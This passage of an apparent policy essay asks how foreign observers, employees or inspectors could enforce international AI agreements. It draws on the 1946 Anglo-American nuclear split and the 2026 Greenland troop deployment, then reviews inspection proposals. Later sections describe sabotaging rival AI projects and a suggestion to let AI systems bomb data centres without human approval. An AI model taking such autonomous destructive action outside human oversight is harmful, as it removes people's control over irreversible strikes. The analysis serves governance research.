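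In early 1947 Roger Makins, a diplomat at the British embassy in Washington, brought a list of requests to Dean Acheson, then the second-ranking official in the State Department. Acheson's *Memorandum of Conversation* records Makins as saying that the British probably knew as much as the Americans about building and detonating bombs. He said they wanted help with twelve or fourteen practical obstacles, mostly at the joint reactor project in Canada, each of which might delay an operation by six months or more. Makins was bargaining and had a reason to make the exchange look equal, but his account fits what the British had been allowed to learn during the war. They had worked on weapon design and knew it well, but they had to work out for themselves much of what the Americans had kept from them, including the metallurgy of plutonium.

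Fakley writes that Britain's post-war programme would have taken a very different course without the wartime collaboration. He does not say how many years the collaboration saved, which is probably impossible to know.

The prospect of a British bomb did not deter the United States from ending the partnership. Truman told Attlee that helping to build a British plant would be unwise, but nothing in his account suggests he expected a refusal to have serious consequences. Britain also seems to have wanted its own bomb whatever the Americans did, so threatening to build one would have given them no reason to continue the partnership. Churchill's scientific adviser had told American officials as early as 1943 that Britain's post-war interest was in weapons.

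The knowledge became useful in bargaining only much later. Britain tested its first hydrogen bomb in November 1957 and a more powerful one in April 1958. Congress amended the McMahon Act that year, and a new agreement let Britain and the United States share weapon designs again. Fakley reports that when cooperation resumed, the two countries found they had developed strikingly similar weapons.

The British hydrogen bomb explains only part of the change. In May 1958 the British foreign secretary traced the proposed amendment to President Eisenhower's declaration of 25 October 1957 (Hansard, 1958), about two weeks before the successful test. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, earlier that month, and Americans were alarmed about falling behind. Britain's progress probably made the amendment easier to justify, since Congress could see that the United States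 would be trading with a capable partner and not giving secrets away.

Britain had already recovered a small part of its veto. According to Time's *National Affairs*, Truman promised Churchill at talks in January 1952 that the United States would not launch atomic attacks from its air bases in Britain without British approval. Because the bombers would have had to take off from British soil, Britain had a stronger position than it had ever had at Los Alamos.

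The twelve years between the McMahon Act and the new agreement are discouraging for AI. Scientists who came home from a leading laboratory might well help their own country catch up, if it had enough computing power. But they would need to do it much faster than the British did, because if a lead in AI ever becomes decisive, it could do so within a few years.

### How far the comparison holds

The members of the British mission were there to help build the bomb and had no mandate to check whether the United States was keeping its promises. In 1947 Makins suggested something closer to resident observers. He told Acheson that full cooperation would ideally mean an exchange of personnel who could examine everything the other country was doing, but that he did not think American law allowed it. By then the United States no longer needed British scientists, and Britain had little to offer in exchange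 for the right to send observers.

Observers with a proper mandate would probably not have saved the partnership. Britain could detect the breach without them, since the information had stopped, but it lacked Schelling's other requirement, the power to punish it.

The United States could also break its word more easily because Britain was an ally that needed American protection and did not fear an American nuclear attack. Britain lost money, time and status. A rival that expected AI to leave it defenceless would have a much stronger motive to respond, possibly with force. But the United States let the British into Los Alamos because they were allies, and it would have been far more reluctant to admit scientists from a rival.

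Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee and naturalized British citizen, came to the United States with the British mission and moved to Los Alamos in 1944. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, he gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the implosion bomb and early ideas about the hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, three years before Britain did. Fuchs was only part of the reason, since the Soviet programme was much larger than Britain's, but his spying may have helped the Soviet Union more than the official partnership helped Britain.

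Soviet spying seems to have hardened a policy that American officials already favoured for other reasons. The Americans had restricted the flow of information once before, in 1942, and they stopped it again months before the Gouzenko affair became public in February 1946. Fuchs did not cause the exclusion of 1946, because nobody in Washington knew about him yet.

Espionage did more damage later. Britain and the United States were negotiating a closer partnership in the autumn of 1949, but the talks collapsed after Fuchs confessed early the next year. *Atomic Shield*, the official American history by Hewlett and Duncan, lists the episode on its contents page as "Fuchs and failure, 1950". Even before the confession, 72 percent of Americans in a September 1949 poll opposed sharing atomic secrets with England.

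Observers in an AI laboratory would pose a similar risk, since anyone who can see enough to detect a violation can probably also learn things worth stealing. If one turned out to be a spy, the host state could expel them all and claim to be protecting itself. It could also falsely accuse one of spying, and the sending state might find it hard to prove its scientist innocent.

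## European soldiers in Greenland in January 2026

In 1946 Britain depended on American protection, so it could do little but complain when the United States broke its word. Denmark depended on the same protection in January 2026, when President Trump was threatening to take Greenland from it. Denmark invited other European countries to send soldiers to the island, and most of those that agreed sent one or two.

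Greenland is a self-governing part of the Danish kingdom, and Denmark is a founding member of NATO. A 1951 treaty already lets the United States keep forces in Greenland, where it has a base at Pituffik in the north-west. Trump had talked about buying Greenland since his first term, and at the start of his second he refused to rule out taking it by force.

The threat became much easier to believe on 3 January 2026, when American forces attacked Venezuela and removed its president, Nicolás Maduro. Three days later, the White House said of Greenland that the "U.S. military is always an option" (WYSU 2026).

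### The deployment

Denmark had opened confidential talks with its allies early in 2025, according to an investigation that the Danish public broadcaster DR published in March 2026. DR's 12 sources included officials, senior officers and intelligence staff in Denmark, France and Germany. They said that by autumn 2025 Denmark and its allies intended to send troops to Greenland during 2026, and that they sped up their plans after the attack on Venezuela.

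On 14 January the Danish and Greenlandic foreign ministers met Vice President Vance and Secretary of State Rubio in Washington and failed to settle the dispute. The same day, Denmark announced that more aircraft, ships and soldiers would arrive in Greenland, some from NATO allies. The Danish-led exercise was called Operation Arctic Endurance.

*European troops arrive in Greenland as talks with US highlight 'disagreement'* (Burrows, Ciobanu and Niemann, 2026) reports that France sent about 15 mountain infantry and Germany sent a reconnaissance team of 13. According to early reports, Sweden, Norway and Finland sent two soldiers each, and the Netherlands and Britain sent one each. Belgium, Iceland and Slovenia also sent one or two people each. Italy, whose defence minister said the numbers sounded like the start of a joke, refused to send soldiers.

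Denmark itself sent far more soldiers. By 18 January over 200, most of them Danish, were in Nuuk, the capital, and at Kangerlussuaq, which has one of the island's main runways.

### What the soldiers were for

The Danish Ministry of Defence said it was expanding its military presence and continuing exercises in Greenland to train for Arctic conditions and strengthen NATO's footprint in the region (*The Danish Armed Forces expand their presence and continue exercises in Greenland*). Germany's defence ministry said its team would explore ways to keep Greenland secure against Russian and Chinese threats (quoted in Blackburn (2026), *European troops in Greenland will not impact Trump's takeover plans*). Søren Andersen, the Danish general in charge of Arctic defence, told reporters that he did not expect an American attack (Fortune, 2026).

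Outside analysts thought the deployment was aimed at least partly at the United States. A CBC analysis, republished by Radio Canada International as *Denmark sets a military tripwire*, called it a message to the United States more than to Russia or China. In that analysis, the political scientist Steve Saideman said that deterring American aggression was "the only reason why they'd be there". Fix and Harris (2026), in *Everything but Territory*, wrote that the Europeans wanted to deter an American fait accompli, although they knew they would lose a military conflict.

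DR's sources later confirmed much of this. They said the aim was to have soldiers from as many countries as possible in Greenland, so that Trump could take the island only through a major hostile act. Danish soldiers had orders to fight back. They had brought blood for transfusions, and explosives to destroy the runways at Nuuk and Kangerlussuaq.

The official explanation was probably more than a cover. Trump publicly argued that the United States should take Greenland because Denmark could not protect it from Russia and China. Having European soldiers train there helped answer that argument, and Burrows and colleagues describe the deployment as partly a signal that an American takeover was unnecessary. The same 15 French soldiers could have both made an attack riskier, as a tripwire does, and taken away the excuse for one, so even if they influenced Trump, it is hard to say how.

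The explosives were for blowing up runways, which would slow an invader down. That is closer to what Poast and Reiter recommend than to a tripwire. But the plan was secret. DR reported the order to carry live ammunition only on 23 January, after Trump had backed down, and the explosives only in March. Unless American intelligence found out earlier, these preparations could not have influenced Trump's decision.

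### Would the allies have fought?

DR could not establish whether the other Europeans would have fought the Americans. A senior German official told its reporters, "I'm glad we didn't have to answer that question." An Estonian minister said in January that Estonian soldiers would not go to Greenland to fight Americans.

The governments that sent soldiers to Greenland did not publicly present them as a deterrent to the United States, whereas the garrison in Schelling's argument represented an open American commitment. If American troops had landed, the German or Swedish government could plausibly have said that its officers were only there to study the terrain. This fits Reiter's finding that governments like to be able to back out.

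European governments could have responded without fighting, for example by closing American bases in Europe or imposing sanctions. Denmark had warned that an attack would end NATO. Fix and Harris doubted that European governments would use the most drastic of these measures, because they relied almost completely on the United States for their defence. But an American president could not be sure of that. He also had more to lose in Europe than he could gain in Greenland, where the 1951 treaty already gave him most of what his generals wanted.

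### Tariffs on the senders

On 15 January the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said the European troops had no effect on Trump's decisions or on his goal of acquiring Greenland. Her statement is weak evidence, since she would almost certainly have said the same if they had affected him. Two days later Trump showed that he had noticed the troops.

Trump complained in a social media post that eight countries had "journeyed to Greenland, for purposes unknown" and called the situation very dangerous. He then announced a 10 percent tariff on all imports from Denmark, Norway, Sweden, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Finland and Britain, which had sent one officer. The tariff would begin on 1 February, rise to 25 percent on 1 June, and continue until the United States had a deal to buy the whole island.

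Trump seems to have chosen which countries to threaten with tariffs based on which had sent soldiers. He might have threatened the same countries anyway because they opposed him, but Italy and Poland, which sent nobody, were not on his list. The tariffs were also apparent leverage to force talks over Greenland's status, according to Fortune's *US allies in Western Europe warn of dangerous spiral over Greenland tariffs* (2026).

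The eight governments replied together the next day. The Norwegian government's *Statement by Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden* (2026) describes Arctic Endurance as a "pre-coordinated Danish exercise" that "poses no threat to anyone", and warns that tariff threats risk a "dangerous downward spiral". European Union leaders said they would not ratify a trade agreement they had recently negotiated with the United States. EU ambassadors discussed retaliatory tariffs on €93 billion of American goods.

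The German team flew home that same Sunday. Its ministry had announced the date before Trump threatened tariffs, so the threat did not cause the departure. Still, soldiers who are scheduled to leave by the weekend are a weak tripwire. Denmark, by contrast, sent more combat troops on 19 January, along with the head of its army.

### How the crisis eased

On 21 January Trump told the World Economic Forum in Davos that he would not use force to take Greenland. But in the same speech he called for "immediate negotiations" on acquiring the island, according to The War Zone's *Trump Now Says He Won’t Use Force To Acquire Greenland*. Later that day he met NATO's secretary-general, Mark Rutte, announced the "framework" of a deal and dropped the tariffs.

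NATO launched its own Arctic mission, Arctic Sentry, on 11 February. Arctic Endurance also continued, with a French contingent training at Kangerlussuaq, and was due to last all year (Danish Defence, *Arctic Endurance continues throughout 2026*). In March the American general responsible for defending North America told senators that he wanted to negotiate access to three more areas of Greenland. He described the 1951 treaty as very favourable to American operations (Noury, 2026, *Denmark planned to blow up Greenland runways if Trump moved to seize*).

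Trump repeated at a NATO summit in July that Greenland would be better off under American control. On 22 September the United States, Denmark and Greenland signed a defence agreement that allows a larger American military presence and gives Washington more control over security on the island. The Danish and Greenlandic governments say they gave up little military sovereignty. As of December 2026, Greenland is still part of the Danish kingdom, and the agreement has settled the immediate dispute.

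### Why did Trump back down?

Trump gave up two threats on 21 January, possibly for different reasons. The soldiers' presence could help explain why he ruled out an invasion, but it doesn't easily explain why he dropped the tariffs, which he had announced after the soldiers arrived.

The United States may not have been planning an invasion that the soldiers could prevent. None of DR's sources had intelligence of a specific American plan to attack Greenland. DR asked the American ambassador in Copenhagen whether such plans had existed, but he did not reply. The same problem came up with West Berlin, but historians of that crisis have records of the Soviet leaders' discussions. No comparable records are available of Trump's discussions in January 2026.

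Economic pressure fits the timing of Trump's reversal better. American share prices fell sharply on 20 January, the first day of trading in New York after the tariff announcement, and he reversed himself the next day. The EU was also preparing to retaliate. But if Trump was worried only about the economy, he could have dropped the tariffs and kept the military threat vague, as he had for a year.

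Congress had also made its opposition clear. Democrats and Republicans travelled to Copenhagen to reassure the Danes, and the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, called the threats "completely inappropriate". In a YouGov poll, 8 percent of Americans supported an invasion and 73 percent opposed it. This domestic opposition may be the best reason to think an invasion was always unlikely, but it is a poor explanation for the change of course on 21 January, because most of it predated the tariff threat.

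Rutte's diplomacy gave Trump something to announce, which surely made it easier to retreat. But Trump ruled out force in his speech, before he announced the framework, and European governments had been offering more or less the same things for weeks. Five days before the speech, Fix and Harris listed a larger NATO presence, more American troops and investment deals among the offers, and judged that the approach was not working. Something else must have made the offer more attractive, and by then the Europeans had also sent soldiers and threatened a trade war.

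The available evidence doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Trump made the decision himself, several pressures reached him within a week, and he has not given a convincing account of which one mattered. Trade and markets seem the most likely reason for the timing. The soldiers may have contributed indirectly, by provoking Trump into threatening tariffs, which united the Europeans and frightened investors, but Danish officials don't seem to have planned that.

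The soldiers did not stop Trump from putting pressure on Denmark, and for four days they made the pressure worse. It is harder to say what they achieved.

### Why several flags might matter

Denmark already had about 150 military personnel in Greenland before the crisis, so an American seizure would have been an attack on Denmark in any case. This raises the question of what a few French, German and Swedish soldiers could add.

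Without soldiers from other European countries in Greenland, the United States might have presented a takeover as a dispute with one small country, Denmark. American aircraft could have landed at Nuuk at night, and by morning those other countries' governments would have been deciding whether to risk their own security over a takeover that had already happened. With their soldiers at the airfield, they would have been involved from the first hour. American troops would have had to shoot, detain or push aside members of several allied armies, and each government would have had to explain to its voters what had happened to its soldiers.

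None of this required the soldiers to die. American forces could have disarmed the Europeans and flown them home, much as Argentina did with the British marines in the Falklands. But that would have been an open act against several states at once, which would probably have mattered inside the United States as well. Saideman wondered whether the American military would obey an order to attack a NATO ally, and an order to arrest soldiers from half a dozen allies would have been even harder to present as routine.

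The soldiers protected only the places where they were stationed. In the CBC analysis, the military historian Sean Maloney suggested that the United States might fly more troops into Pituffik, its existing base. It could have done so without harming any of the European soldiers, and it could have cited the 1951 treaty as justification.

A joint deployment is also only as strong as its least committed country. Trump threatened all eight countries with the same tariff, which gave them a strong reason to stay together. He might have done better to exempt the first government to call its officers home. Britain and Norway would have been the obvious ones to approach, because they are outside the EU and could not count on its trade retaliation.

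Observers from several countries in an AI laboratory could have some of the same effect, since a leading state that barred them all would start a dispute with all of their governments at once. But the soldiers were in Greenland at Denmark's invitation, and the United States had no right to send them away. In the AI case, the leading state would be the host and could send the observers home.

The host country could also punish governments for taking part. Trump threatened a tariff on everything Britain sold to the United States after Britain had sent one officer to Greenland for a few days. A government considering posting two scientists to an American or Chinese AI company would have to consider whether the host might come to resent them and retaliate against its exports or its supply of AI chips. Many governments might decide that the posting was not worth the risk.

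## Foreign nationals already working in AI companies

American AI companies already employ far more foreigners than any inspection agreement would send them. If having foreigners in its laboratories were enough to restrain a state, the United States should already be somewhat restrained. Governments value these researchers, and both Washington and Beijing have recently made it harder for them to move. But it is hard to find a case in which either government changed its AI policy because of the foreigners in its laboratories.

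### How many there are

The leading companies do not publish their employees' nationalities, so outsiders have relied on proxies such as where employees studied. The Economist reported in March 2026 that 15 percent of 483 people who contributed to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. The group included marketing, design and leadership staff, so the share among researchers may well be higher.

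When Mark Zuckerberg unveiled Meta's Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, he named 11 researchers joining it. All 11 were immigrants and seven were born in China, according to Metz and Tan (2025), in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*. A leaked list of the lab's researchers described half of them as coming from China. But Zuckerberg was recruiting stars, and ordinary teams may have a different mix of nationalities.

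The largest count covers people who write academic papers. *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang (Carnegie Endowment, September 2026), traced more than 10,000 authors from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Of these, 57 percent had taken their first degrees in China and 13 percent in the United States, but 34 percent worked in the United States. Although about 89 percent of the American-educated authors had stayed in the country, about two-thirds of the researchers working there had taken their first degrees abroad.

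Many of these authors work at universities, and staff at secretive companies publish less, so the proportions inside OpenAI or Anthropic could be quite different.

The Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, gives a much lower figure in *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance*. It estimates that people on H-1B visas, the main temporary visa for skilled workers, make up 4.3 percent of the US AI workforce. It took the share of approved H-1B job applications that were for AI work, applied it to the annual cap of 85,000 visas, and assumed that each worker stays six years. The estimate leaves out foreigners with green cards or other visas. The total number of AI jobs is also very uncertain, with estimates from about 50,000 to 200,000.

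None of these figures measures citizenship. Many Chinese-born researchers have presumably become American citizens, and no foreign government could recall them or claim to be avenging its own citizens if someone mistreated them.

### Employees and observers

When OpenAI hires an engineer from Shanghai or Toronto to build AI systems, the engineer has no mandate from a government and no duty to report home. Telling a foreign government about the company's research would normally break the engineer's contract and could be a crime.

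Employees also see mainly their own part of the work. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes inspectors with the right to read internal messages, code and records of computing use, and to question staff. An ordinary engineer who did the same across the company would soon have to explain why.

Foreign employees are also much easier to remove than official observers would be. If a company locked out an official observer, the sending state could complain that the host state had broken an agreement, but a government usually has no standing to ask why a company fired an engineer who is one of its citizens. H-1B workers who lose their jobs generally have 60 days to find a new employer, change their status or leave the United States, so a firing can lead to a worker's departure without any official ordering it.

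Foreign employees also have private loyalties. Many moved to work on the most advanced systems, and they may care more about their colleagues or their shares in the company than about the government they left. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher who left Anthropic, wrote publicly that the company's statements about China were part of the reason. Yao then joined Google DeepMind, so the American AI industry did not lose a researcher.

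Staff have more influence when they act together. On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies urged the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message, according to AI Frontiers. Foreign staff could join such campaigns, but their influence would come from the companies' need for employees, not from their nationality.

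Like official observers, foreign employees might make their home governments hesitate to attack the laboratory. But those governments did not send them, and may feel less responsible for people who chose to emigrate.

### Bans and travel limits by home states

A government could try to use its emigrants as leverage. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill suggests that countries could threaten to ban their citizens from working on AI projects based in the United States, as one way to stop it from building AGI alone. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. MacAskill also lists talent as an inducement not to build it alone, since foreign researchers might be more willing to help if the United States would not end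 up wholly dominant.

The US set a partial precedent in October 2022, when new export rules barred Americans from supporting some advanced chipmaking in China without a licence.

A ban would depend heavily on the researchers' cooperation. Canada could forbid its citizens to work for OpenAI, but it could not make them leave California. Someone with a good salary and a green card might stay and apply for American citizenship.

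China has done the most to control its AI researchers' movements, but it has focused on those still in China. In 2025 the authorities told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, according to The Wall Street Journal. Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reports that by May 2026 they were requiring some staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad. Officials chose people by their perceived importance to the country as well as by seniority or employer.

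The Manus case went further. Manus was an AI company that started in China and moved to Singapore, and Meta bought it for $2 billion. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Beijing demanded that Meta unwind the purchase and stopped Manus's co-founders from leaving China, even though the company had relocated.

In September, Bloomberg's sources said that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval to travel, even for short trips. 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令 嚴防AI技術外流*, notes that this was not a complete ban and that it was unclear whether the rule covered the families of everyone under restriction. The evidence for these curbs comes mostly from anonymous sources.

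But China has also published a regulation, in force since 15 September, that could affect people who work abroad (*Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, 2026, in English at Sinocism). If citizens commit offences abroad that endanger "national security and interests", the authorities can stop them from leaving China for six months to three years after they return. A separate provision, which sets no time limit, covers people who break technology export rules in ways that may endanger China's industrial or technological security.

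It is uncertain how much this threatens Chinese staff at American AI companies. The lawyers Song and Guan read the technology provision narrowly and say the authorities cannot restrict someone solely because of their job or employer. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore is more worried. He says in AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that security and criminal offences "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted". Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) points out that Chinese diplomats and provincial governments may be the ones judging what a person did abroad. The Japanese news agency Kyodo reported that the Chinese government was also aiming the rules at its citizens who work for foreign companies.

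A Chinese researcher at OpenAI might therefore hesitate to visit family in China. The researcher could quit OpenAI, but might just stop going home, and the regulation would then tie the researcher more closely to the United States. Bloomberg describes a similar problem with the travel curbs, which may push ambitious engineers to leave China earlier in their careers.

### Exclusion by host states

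The host state has an easier job because it controls the visas and can also control access to the buildings. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the country. The same month NASA confirmed that it had restricted Chinese nationals' access to its facilities and networks. The restriction affected people with valid US visas and did not require deporting anyone. China, by contrast, has been trying to recruit foreign researchers with a new visa for scientists and generous research grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

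A host state can also stop foreigners from leaving. Chong mentions Min Zin, an American political analyst whom China detained in June 2026. The US government says the detention was improper, while China says Min Zin was suspected of breaking the law. An American observer in a Chinese laboratory would run the same risk.

Excluding foreign nationals harms the host country, though the effect is hard to isolate. From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also prosecuted academics accused of hiding ties to Chinese institutions. Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites studies that found that the number of Chinese-origin researchers leaving the United States for China rose sharply across many disciplines during five years of mounting tension. The prosecutions are a plausible cause, but the pandemic and better jobs in China probably mattered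 too.

By contrast, most top AI researchers already in the United States stayed, and the loss seems to have come from people who never arrived. Among the Chinese-educated authors in Ma and Yang's data, the share working in China rose from 57 percent in 2022 to 69 percent in 2025. Ma and Yang attribute this partly to China's booming AI industry and partly to tighter American visa rules. Over the same period the US share of all authors fell from 46 to 34 percent, although the 2025 sample was much larger and they used AI tools to process it.

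Some of the people a host loses will help its competitors. The Hoover Institution studied the researchers named on papers by DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company. Of those who had moved between countries, 70.3 percent ended up in China. That is a poor estimate of how many researchers return to China in general, because anyone writing papers for a Chinese company is likely to live there. DeepSeek also did not depend mainly on returnees, since more than half the researchers with known affiliations had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions.

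These harms build up slowly, which makes them easy for a government to accept. In 2020 the United States restricted entry for some Chinese graduate students and researchers, and presidents of both parties kept the policy. According to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), Ma was still calling for its repeal in The Washington Post in November 2026, arguing that American progress in frontier AI depends heavily on Chinese talent.

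China protested against the prosecutions and visa limits, but there is no well-known case of it ordering its researchers out of American laboratories in retaliation. It also had little scope to retaliate by expelling American researchers, since in Ma and Yang's data about 30 Chinese-educated researchers worked in the United States for every American-educated one in China.

China may also have had little reason to object strongly, because a scientist whom the United States drives out may go home and join a Chinese company, as Beijing has been trying to encourage. A tripwire works only if the sending state wants to punish the other side for what happens to its people, but China may benefit when its scientists are driven out.

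The risk of losing talent therefore gives the host state a reason to retain its foreign researchers, but not much reason to comply with an AI agreement. A company could break the agreement while some of those researchers worked on the forbidden model.

### Families at home

The Chinese government has some power over researchers abroad who have relatives in China. These relatives are more like hostages than the researchers are, but Beijing can use them only to make the researchers obey, not to restrain the United States. AI Frontiers warns that Chinese nationals at American laboratories could face bribery or coercion to spy.

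A coerced employee might detect a violation that an official observer would have reported. But the home government could not easily publicize the violation without exposing its source and admitting to espionage. If it stayed silent, the American public and other governments would not know about the violation, so the US president would face few audience costs.

The possibility of coercion also harms foreign employees whom nobody has approached. The host state cannot tell which of them are under pressure, and may keep all of them away from sensitive work. Official observers would at least report to their governments openly, so the host state could negotiate in advance what they were allowed to see.

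### When AI does more of the research

The less a company needs its foreign researchers, the weaker the threat to withdraw them, and the companies are trying to reduce that need. Most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data and help automate work, according to AI Frontiers. A foreign researcher who obeyed an order to go home might leave behind a detailed record of how to do the job. The July 2026 appeal by AI company employees was about automated AI development, and two of the leading developers supported it.

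American companies would probably suffer badly if most of their foreign researchers left next month, and the remaining researchers could not replace them quickly. But a departure on that scale would require several governments to act together and most of their citizens to obey. If only one country withdrew its people, the companies could recruit elsewhere or give more of the work to AI systems.

MacAskill argues in a Forethought note that drastic measures become more plausible when governments think they are close to AGI, because they fear losing all their power to whoever builds it first. The threat of a ban on working for American companies would then be easier to believe, but by that stage AI might be doing much of the researchers' work.

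## Proposals to station foreign inspectors inside AI labs

Unlike foreign employees, official inspectors would have a mandate. Some recent proposals would send inspectors into AI companies to enforce an agreement between the United States and China. Others would put the laboratory under the control of several countries. The proposals differ considerably on what would happen if the host government shut the foreigners out, and some barely discuss it.

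### What the inspectors would do

The proposal closest to a resident observer is whole-lab inspection. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks suggested the idea, and AI Frontiers published a guest commentary proposing it in August 2026. American inspectors would work inside Chinese AI companies and Chinese inspectors inside American ones. They could read nearly everything, about as much as the company's own head of information security, but change nothing. They could have AI agents search the records for signs of a violation and then follow up in person.

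With that much access, inspectors could enforce specific rules. They could examine the largest computing jobs to see whether a company was using AI to design better AI, and limit how long AI agents worked on their own. They could also measure how much a model had improved during post-training, the stage in which a company teaches a trained model particular skills, and block its release if it had improved too much. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a more basic inspection, in which visiting inspectors count the chips in a data centre and set up cameras to make sure none are removed.

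The host could still break the agreement in a building that the inspectors did not know about. AI Frontiers answers that very few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could compare those companies' production and sales records with the chips at the known sites. They could also check satellite images and electricity use for signs of hidden sites.

*AI 2040* (July 2026) relies on the same method. In this scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. The group calls it Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written for Astral Codex Ten by a contributor to the scenario, explains that both countries would move their AI chips into licensed data centres, where each could send auditors to check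 on the other. More auditors would work in the chip factories.

The group estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips this way. It calculates that a country that hid the rest and used them all for dangerous military AI would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says they worked through a case in which China builds a secret project under a hydroelectric power station. He argues that if such a small project could reach superintelligence in two years, the main projects could do it in a few months. That speed would protect the other country only if it noticed the secret project in time.

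Kokotajlo would prefer not to depend on inspectors. Plan A would make companies publish how they train their models, so that rival companies, academics and the public could look for violations. He thinks independent auditors would be much better than nothing, but everyone would have to trust that nobody had corrupted them, and the auditors could not discuss their work with outsiders. Breaking the secret wartime promises to Britain had few consequences, and the same might be true of a violation that appeared only in a confidential report.

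A third proposal would stop the most advanced AI development altogether. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The institute believes that superintelligence built with anything like current methods could cause human extinction.

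The treaty would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². The ban is strict enough to have prohibited the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

The treaty would also ban research that led toward superintelligence or made violations harder to detect. Countries would enforce this ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers. To find hidden chips, they would use intelligence work, electricity monitoring and challenge inspections, in which one country asks to see a site it suspects. A host could obstruct a challenge inspection by keeping the inspectors at the gate, without expelling anyone.

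### If the host shuts them out

AI Frontiers briefly considers what would happen if the United States or China refused to admit inspectors, or admitted them and later revoked their access. It says the other country could still slow its rival's AI development by restricting chip exports, sabotaging important suppliers, tampering with training data, or attacking the chips with malicious software, as the Stuxnet worm attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had already proposed a general deterrent called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate AI.

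A government could do all of this even if it had never sent an inspector. AI Frontiers proposes the same punishment for a country that expels inspectors as for one that never admits them. The inspectors could raise the alarm, but their presence would not make the punishment harsher or more likely.

The threat of chip restrictions also has limits. The host would keep the chips it already had, so a ban might take years to hurt. The United States already restricts chip exports to China, so it has less left to threaten.

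Sabotage could work faster. A cyberattack would not endanger the inspectors, so the host could not use them as a shield, as the Bosnian Serbs used peacekeepers. But the risk of sabotage gives the host a good reason not to admit inspectors, because someone who has spent a year reading a company's code and watching its computing jobs knows a lot about how to disrupt them. AI Frontiers does not address this problem. The problem seems serious only if the host expects the agreement to fail, but the host probably would expect that.

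Scher and colleagues list more conventional penalties, including sanctions and visa bans, but their coalition would also disrupt a superintelligence project if necessary. The United States and China would be the first members of the council governing the agreement, and they could plausibly use these penalties together against a third country. If one of them broke the agreement, the other would have to act with whatever allies it could find, using threats it can already make.

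Plan A has a more drastic penalty, which Kokotajlo calls mutually assured compute destruction. Each country could destroy the data centres that the other had built since signing. The penalty responds to his worry that a failed deal could be worse than no deal, because the world would have accumulated far more chips in the meantime. Countries that were a year away from superintelligence when they signed might be only a month away when the deal collapsed.

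He suggests two ways to arrange this. Chips could stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival country. Or the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China could build its own in Canada, where the rival could seize them. One of the situations Kokotajlo has in mind is an end to transparency, so a government that threw out the auditors could in principle lose its new data centres. But he expects a country to use this power only as a last resort, since the other side would presumably retaliate in kind.

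The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has almost no procedure for settling disputes before that point. In the scenario's example, the American president and Xi Jinping yell at each other over a risky line of research until they agree to ban it. One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better idea. The author also thought even this loose arrangement would be a big improvement on the present.

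Small violations are a particular problem for inspectors. Schelling's remedy was a small penalty for each one. If a host kept one auditor out of one building for a week, nobody would destroy its data centres in response, and the two countries would have no agreed smaller penalty.

The essay also points out that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts might disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. Expelling all the inspectors would be much easier to recognize, though a careful host would avoid such an obvious step.

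### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* is broadly sympathetic to the plan but doubts that a wronged country would go through with destroying the other's data centres. The United States doesn't attack Russia because Russia would strike back. By the same logic, China might leave American data centres alone because the United States would destroy Chinese ones in return. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the new American data centres and lose its own, or it could keep its own and join the race.

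China might even fall further behind by carrying out the threat, because both countries would keep some older chips in storage, most of them American. Forethought calculates that the American advantage in computing power would grow from about 2:1 to about 10:1. A real threat would also have to cover chip factories and robots, since the cheater could otherwise rebuild quickly. By then these might make up most of the physical economy, and companies would lobby hard against destroying them.

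If a government spent several days deciding what to do, the delay could be disastrous. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times more computing power would make runaway AI progress about five times faster. Forethought calculates from this that progress that would have taken a year without the deal might take about two weeks in 2033 and a day or less in 2040.

Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy. It also suggests halting chip production during the pause and letting the software improve slowly, so that a collapse of the deal would be less dangerous.

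### Sharing control of the laboratory

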